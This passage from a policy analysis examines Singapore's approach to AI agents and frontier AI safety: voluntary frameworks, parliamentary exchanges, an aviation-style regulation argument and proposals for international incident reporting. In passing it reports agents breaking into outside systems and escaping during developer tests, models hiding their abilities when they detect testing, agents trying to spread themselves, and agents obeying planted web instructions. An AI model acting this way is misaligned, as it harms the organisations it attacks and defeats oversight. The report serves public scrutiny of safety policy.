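The checkpoints for human approval matter most when an agent could do irreversible damage, such as permanently deleting data. They can also catch unusual behaviour. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as its median distance. A shop might let its refund agent pay small claims alone but have it send large ones to an employee and log both.

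April Chin, co-chief executive of the AI testing company Resaro, said the framework "fills a critical gap in policy guidance", according to Marketech APAC. Resaro has a commercial interest in such guidance and was among the five companies IMDA accredited in October.

In May 2026, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would turn the framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. She also asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability when no rule requires organisations to tell people they are dealing with an AI agent.

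On accountability, MDDI (2026) said that under the framework's recommendations, organisations "should not" allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users at the start that they are dealing with an agent. This was accurate, but Lim was concerned about organisations that do not follow the recommendations.

The ministry did not say what would lead it to legislate. It said that uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary. An adjusted framework could still be voluntary. The ministry had a reasonable case for waiting, since a detailed rule written in early 2026 might have fitted agents badly by the end of the year. But it could have named a condition for reconsidering, such as a serious incident or widespread disregard of the guidance, without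 drafting the rule.

Later questions drew little new information. In August, Cai asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy agents and whether requirements for high-consequence uses would become mandatory. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's principles and answered the second question by referring him to its July reply to Yeo. It did not define a standard of care, which would matter to a court deciding whether a company had been negligent.

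IMDA's new transparency guidelines for chatbots are also voluntary. In September the MP Cassandra Lee asked whether disclosure under them would become compulsory for sensitive uses such as healthcare or services for children, and what would inform that decision. MDDI (2026) listed the same three factors as in July: the use, the harm and the adequacy of existing measures. The July reply had become the ministry's standard answer on binding rules, though it gave no threshold for introducing them.

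### Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses

The ministers' tone changed after AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' computer systems. In his National Day Rally speech on 23 August 2026, Wong called such developments unsettling and said that Singapore would "build coalitions around practical safeguards" (Leow, 2026, *NDR 2026*). News emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health system in June.

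At least three MPs then asked how Singapore would handle such risks. In a written reply on 6 October, Josephine Teo said that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. She added that the government was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) and CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Neither account includes a list of high-risk uses, a timetable or a commitment to legislate.

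Tan Kiat How, a Senior Minister of State at MDDI, took further questions the next day. He said the ministry was reviewing how to "adapt and strengthen" its frameworks for more autonomous systems (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The ministry had used almost the same sentence in its reply to Low a year earlier, and his description of the risks as "extensions of existing challenges" also came from that reply. The review was therefore at least a year old, but the explicit focus on stronger safeguards for high-risk uses was new.

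The MP Alex Yam asked whether developers must promptly notify Singapore of incidents like the Australian breach, which OpenAI had discovered in August but alerted the authorities to only weeks later. Tan Kiat How said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems quickly. He put the main burden on Singapore's own organisations, which "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us".

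That is sensible advice on security, because criminals will not report themselves. It does not answer Yam's question about developers, who may be the first to know what their agent did. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act requires owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as power and banking, to report incidents that affect them. That requirement does not cover a foreign developer whose agent causes an incident. Tan Kiat How said the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules, so it could still require developers to report.

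He also described a more ordinary failure at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, where an employee used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. This case fits the ministry's argument better than the Australian breach does, because data protection law already makes companies responsible for customers' details, whatever tool their staff use.

MDDI applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks that use AI, telling Parliament that they amplify an existing risk and are not a "wholly new category". Regulators can already impose requirements on critical infrastructure, and Tan Kiat How said they work with operators on safeguards "whether voluntary or not". Stronger rules for high-risk uses could therefore come sector by sector, without a general AI law. MAS plans to consult the financial industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

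The government has so far preferred co-operation with the companies that build the most advanced models. K Shanmugam, the Coordinating Minister for National Security, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries had approached these companies for greater transparency, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

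On 4 November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an AI agent's identity and permissions. Jasmin Lau supported the aim but said only that the government would assess whether such a registry "may eventually be needed", according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). She pointed to smaller projects already under way. GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them. IMDA is working with companies including Google and Cloudflare on whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents.

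In finance, MAS and industry have developed a method that checks and records an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Firms have tested it in areas including payments and wealth management, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). These projects create no legal duty, but they could supply the technical basis for a later one.

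### TraceTogether and the limits of an assurance

Until the government makes a safeguard binding, the public has to rely on ministers' word that they will act when necessary. A dispute over personal data from TraceTogether, Singapore's COVID-19 contact-tracing system, tested how much such an assurance can protect people, though the dispute did not involve AI.

GovTech launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded identifiers over Bluetooth when they were near each other, and each stored its own record of these contacts for a limited time. If a user caught COVID-19, health officials could ask for the record and trace the people who had been nearby. The system needed most of the population to take part, so public trust was essential.

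On 8 June 2020 Balakrishnan, then the minister in charge of Smart Nation, told a press conference that TraceTogether data was "purely for contact tracing". On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, then Minister of State for Home Affairs, told Parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code, a general law that lets police demand evidence, gave them this power.

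Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of the Code when he gave the assurance. He said that, to his knowledge, police had used the power once, in a murder investigation. In February he took responsibility for the mistake and told Parliament that a member of the public had raised the issue with him in late October 2020, about two months before the government disclosed it.

If his explanation is right, the original statement was an honest error. The problem in this case came from existing law. Parliament had given the police a power that the minister responsible for the programme could not limit with a promise, however sincere, and the police answered to a different minister.

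On 2 February 2021 Parliament passed a law that restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. Officials who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The law did not restore the original promise that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

The government went from disclosure to legislation in less than a month, which supports the ministry's claim that it can act quickly once it accepts that there is a gap. But it made the disclosure in answer to an MP, Christopher de Souza, who had asked whether police could use the data.

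## What the ministers say about the safety of advanced AI

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Singapore can set rules for how its own banks and hospitals use these models, but it has little power over how the developers train and test them. Its ministers have therefore argued for shared tests, incident reporting and, since September 2026, new international institutions. Josephine Teo has spoken on the subject most often, while Wong and Balakrishnan have made the more ambitious proposals.

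### Josephine Teo's case for safety

Teo argues that safety will help Singapore attract AI companies and persuade people to use what they build. She made this case at length on 18 May 2026 at the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety, a yearly forum that IMDA set up. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She wants Singapore to compete as a place where hospitals, banks and transport operators trust AI enough to depend on it.

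Teo named four concerns: people losing confidence in what they see and hear, cyberattacks, jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies whose systems Singapore "cannot fully inspect". Two weeks earlier, MPs had asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Teo said experts were also raising loss of human control as a security concern, and mentioned studies suggesting that AI agents might try to spread themselves at the expense of safety. She asked developers to take responsibility and be open about what their systems can do, but proposed no penalty for those that refuse.

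In February, Teo had been more cautious about distant risks. At a panel on that year's International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, she advised Southeast Asian governments to begin with "near and present dangers" such as abusive AI-generated images. Otherwise, she said, ministers might find the subject too theoretical and lose interest. She also warned that badly targeted rules could make citizens falsely believe they were protected (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026).

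She said it is unreasonable to expect people who use AI to set their own safety conditions, just as a family buying a sofa from IKEA relies on the company to have tested it. She added that governments had to work out which requirements to make mandatory and where insurance or other incentives would work better.

Teo made a similar argument on 7 July in Geneva, at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called there for worldwide controls on AI. Teo proposed more modest steps, calling for practical guidelines, updated laws, work on technical standards and an admission that much about the risks is unknown. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, she said the need was urgent because people will not use a technology they do not trust.

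### The comparison with civil aviation

Teo made that claim about trust the first step of a longer argument in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026. Five days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had urged AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Teo was responding to this debate, and *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee Li Ying, 2026) reports her post in some detail.

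Teo wrote that people rely on a technology regularly only when they trust it. They trust flying because thousands of standards and regulations govern how manufacturers build aircraft, how engineers service them and how controllers manage the airspace. Without that assurance, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. Teo argued that AI will need "similar set-ups" in time, and that the work has to begin now because the safeguards still require research and testing.

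The first step in Teo's argument is too strong as a general claim. AI use among Singapore's smaller firms more than tripled in a year under voluntary guidance. People will try an unproven tool if its mistakes do little harm, as when a chatbot drafts a clumsy email. The claim is more convincing for medical diagnosis or air traffic control, where the government wants AI to do more and a mistake could kill someone.

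The second step depends on enforcement. An airline that fails its safety inspections can lose the right to fly. Teo cited AI Verify, the Model AI Governance Framework and the Singapore AI Safety Institute as examples of Singapore's work on AI, but none of them can take a product off the market. If her comparison is taken seriously, it supports binding rules, though she gave no date for them.

How well the rest of the comparison works varies from one part of the aviation system to another.

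In April 2025, Teo named aviation among the fields in which Singapore has long held high standards, then added that "the science of AI safety is still in its early stages" (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, 2025). An engineer can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces expected in flight. But tests of an AI system's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment, as Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Some models can also tell that they are being tested and may hide what they can do.

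Teo said in May that accrediting AI testers would help businesses that ask "who can I trust as a tester?", but hiring a tester is generally voluntary. In aviation, by contrast, regulators must approve a design before an airline can carry passengers on it, and manufacturers need further approval for major changes. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, and their customers then connect the models to new tools and data.

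The comparison with aviation works well for accident reporting. Under international rules, countries investigate serious air accidents to prevent the next one, without assigning blame, and publish what they find. Song and colleagues also use aviation as a model, noting that Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but co-operate on safety information. AI companies have a similar reason to co-operate, since one company's accident can damage confidence in all of them, but they lack a common international system for doing so.

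Teo had used an earlier version of the comparison in February, when she pointed out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but must care how safely they build aircraft, because millions of people pass through its airport. Singapore also has power over those aircraft. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, its aviation authority suspended the model's flights into and out of the country, a day before the US regulator grounded it.

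An aviation regulator can ground a fleet without the manufacturer's cooperation because aircraft have to land somewhere. An AI agent, however, can break into a Singapore computer from a server abroad, and blocking a chatbot's website or telling Singapore's banks not to use a model would not stop it. For now, Singapore relies on persuasion. At a closed-door meeting in October, several countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reporting, according to Nicolas Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) reports that Shanmugam said the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation".

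### Why Teo calls the companies' safeguards insufficient

More incidents came to light in the two weeks after the aviation post. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI agent's breach of a government health system. A week later the research firm Transluce said AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. On 2 October Teo wrote on social media that frontier developers' safeguards against misuse were important but not enough (Kenny Chee, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, 2026). These safeguards include content filters, user verification and testing before release (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026).

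Her reason was that criminals can turn to openly available models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. They could do this however careful the leading companies became. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. A dangerous ability that a company restricts today could therefore appear in a model that anyone can download within a year. Teo concluded that Singapore had "no better alternative" to stronger cyberdefences, and she encouraged organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

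Company safeguards therefore cannot stop every criminal. The incidents that had put AI safety in the news involved agents from leading developers, several of which escaped during the developers' own tests. Teo treated such behaviour as a problem separate from criminal misuse. An agent might misunderstand its instructions, follow malicious ones planted on a website or take actions nobody intended, so actions with a larger potential impact need stronger safeguards and more human oversight.

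She cited two measures for agents, IMDA's voluntary framework and trials in isolated "sandbox" environments. Both can help a Singapore company that deploys an agent, but they do little about a test that a developer runs abroad. For such tests, her call for international co-operation on testing matters more than the domestic guidance.

### What the Singapore AI Safety Institute can do

In 2024, the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, the national AI safety institute. The institute tests models for safety risks and works with its counterparts abroad. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) deals with AI agents.

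It is a research body with no apparent power to demand an unreleased model or stop a release, so its access to frontier systems presumably depends on what developers agree to provide. Its findings can still help a government judge the risks for itself. Teo told the May conference that "we are sunk" without such expertise in public institutions.

### How researchers wrote the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from the first International Scientific Exchange, held on 26 April 2025. The physicist Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that a global AI summit in Paris that February had left the "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Singapore's government brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to look for agreement on research.

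A committee of eight, including Bengio, Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, wrote a draft before the meeting. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research plans from companies, academics and government institutes. Participants commented in person and in writing, and the committee revised the text over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement. IMDA staff helped co-ordinate the writing.

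The 2025 edition divides the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack.
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, designing it to behave that way and verifying that it does.
- **Control:** monitoring a system once it is in use, and intervening when something goes wrong.

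The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research, which probably made it easier for people from rival companies and countries to agree. Contributors took part as individuals, so their names on the document don't commit OpenAI or the Chinese Academy of Sciences to anything. The word "consensus" refers to what these researchers think is worth studying and does not mean that governments have agreed on rules.

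The second exchange, in May 2026, produced a new edition with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of control. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that societies need to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them. They added a companion report on AI agents with ten principles, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access it needs) and "interruptibility" (making sure people can stop it).

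The new edition is still officially "not a policy document", but it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. If so, part of the problem is getting companies to use what researchers already know, and Singapore can work on that without waiting for better science.

### Balakrishnan's warnings as Foreign Minister

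Balakrishnan made his clearest statements on AI risk after he gave up the Smart Nation post in May 2021. He had presented the 2019 AI strategy abroad as Smart Nation minister, but that strategy was mainly about using the technology. He made all the statements below as Foreign Minister.

On 22 September 2023 he told the UN General Assembly that countries should co-operate to ensure AI is used responsibly and equitably, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore supports global AI norms*. On 27 September 2025 he told the Assembly that AI could help with peacekeeping and humanitarian work but "requires guardrails" (United Nations, 2025). Both statements were general enough that many foreign ministers could have made them.

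He was much more specific in 2026. On 25 September, at an Asia Society event, he called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI's kill switch, even its creator, "is fooling you". He also warned of rogue actors using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and of convincing fake images and videos. "I'm not a doomsdayer, but I think the risks are very high," he said, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

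The next day he told the General Assembly that countries should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves many details to later agreements. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested an international institution for common technical standards and compared its functions with those of the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

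The two agencies represent quite different levels of ambition. The telecommunication union mainly helps countries agree on standards and share radio frequencies, while the atomic agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Balakrishnan did not say whether inspectors should have similar access to AI laboratories. He proposed only to "explore all options".

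### Wong's proposals for a global body and incident reports

A few days before Balakrishnan spoke, Wong had joined a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Its signatories, initially 20 countries and the European Commission, want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols and governments to co-ordinate standards. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports that they also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. A call to "explore" such an institution is weaker than the call for binding oversight that Garekar describes.

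Tan Kiat How also spoke of thresholds on 24 September, at a forum on ties with China. He said countries could regulate AI differently but should agree on how to evaluate powerful models, when extra safeguards should begin and how to report incidents. He wanted them to keep talking "even when competition is intense", Lee Li Ying (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*. The government therefore accepts in principle thresholds for what a model can do, but MDDI has set none for when a use of AI in Singapore would need a law.

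On 12 October, at an event held by the Singapore bank DBS, Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and progressively tighten requirements, according to Zaidi (2026), in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*. He went further than Teo, who had spoken of countries pooling expertise and comparing test results, and of aviation-style arrangements at some later date. The body Wong proposed would need the consent of the countries where the systems' developers are based. On 22 September, at the UN gathering where Balakrishnan spoke, US President Donald Trump had again called AI safety warnings a hoax.

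Wong made a second, smaller and more practical proposal on 28 October. At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, he suggested a pilot for sharing reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, citing aviation as the model. He said most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses encounter failures in their own use of the models. Many of these failures cause no harm, so existing rules don't require anyone to report them. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then try out secure ways to exchange it.

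This would put one part of Teo's comparison into practice. For instance, if an AI agent at a Singapore bank tried to make an unauthorised payment and an employee stopped it, a bank in Finland using the same model could learn of the danger before losing any money.

The scheme would have gaps because users can report only what they notice. In the Australian case OpenAI discovered the breach, so a system that relied on users would probably have missed it until the company disclosed it. Participation would also be voluntary, and the exchange would respect commercial and security sensitivities. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway announced expert-level talks after the meeting but set no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

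### Whether any minister supports a slowdown

No Singapore minister appears to have backed a slowdown of frontier AI development. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei's September call for one, but Teo's post five days later did not endorse it. She wrote that as AI grows more capable "its safeguards must keep pace", calling for faster safety work but not for developers to wait for it.

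Balakrishnan rejected the idea openly. "It is too late to call for a halt," he told the General Assembly, citing superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies. This argument is about feasibility and applies most clearly to a complete stop. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, and some of the companies with the most to gain had agreed with him. But Balakrishnan had also said at the Asia Society that he did not believe in "just putting the brakes on AI". He preferred to develop safeguards while the technology advanced, and compared this to fitting a fast car with brakes and seat belts.

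Wong's global body could still slow some developers if it tightened its requirements beyond what they could meet. US aviation regulators, for example, grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, but let other aircraft keep flying. A similar power over AI would let a regulator hold back a particular model without halting the whole industry. Wong's proposal comes closest to this, but he has not said whether the body could block a release or what would happen if a developer ignored it.
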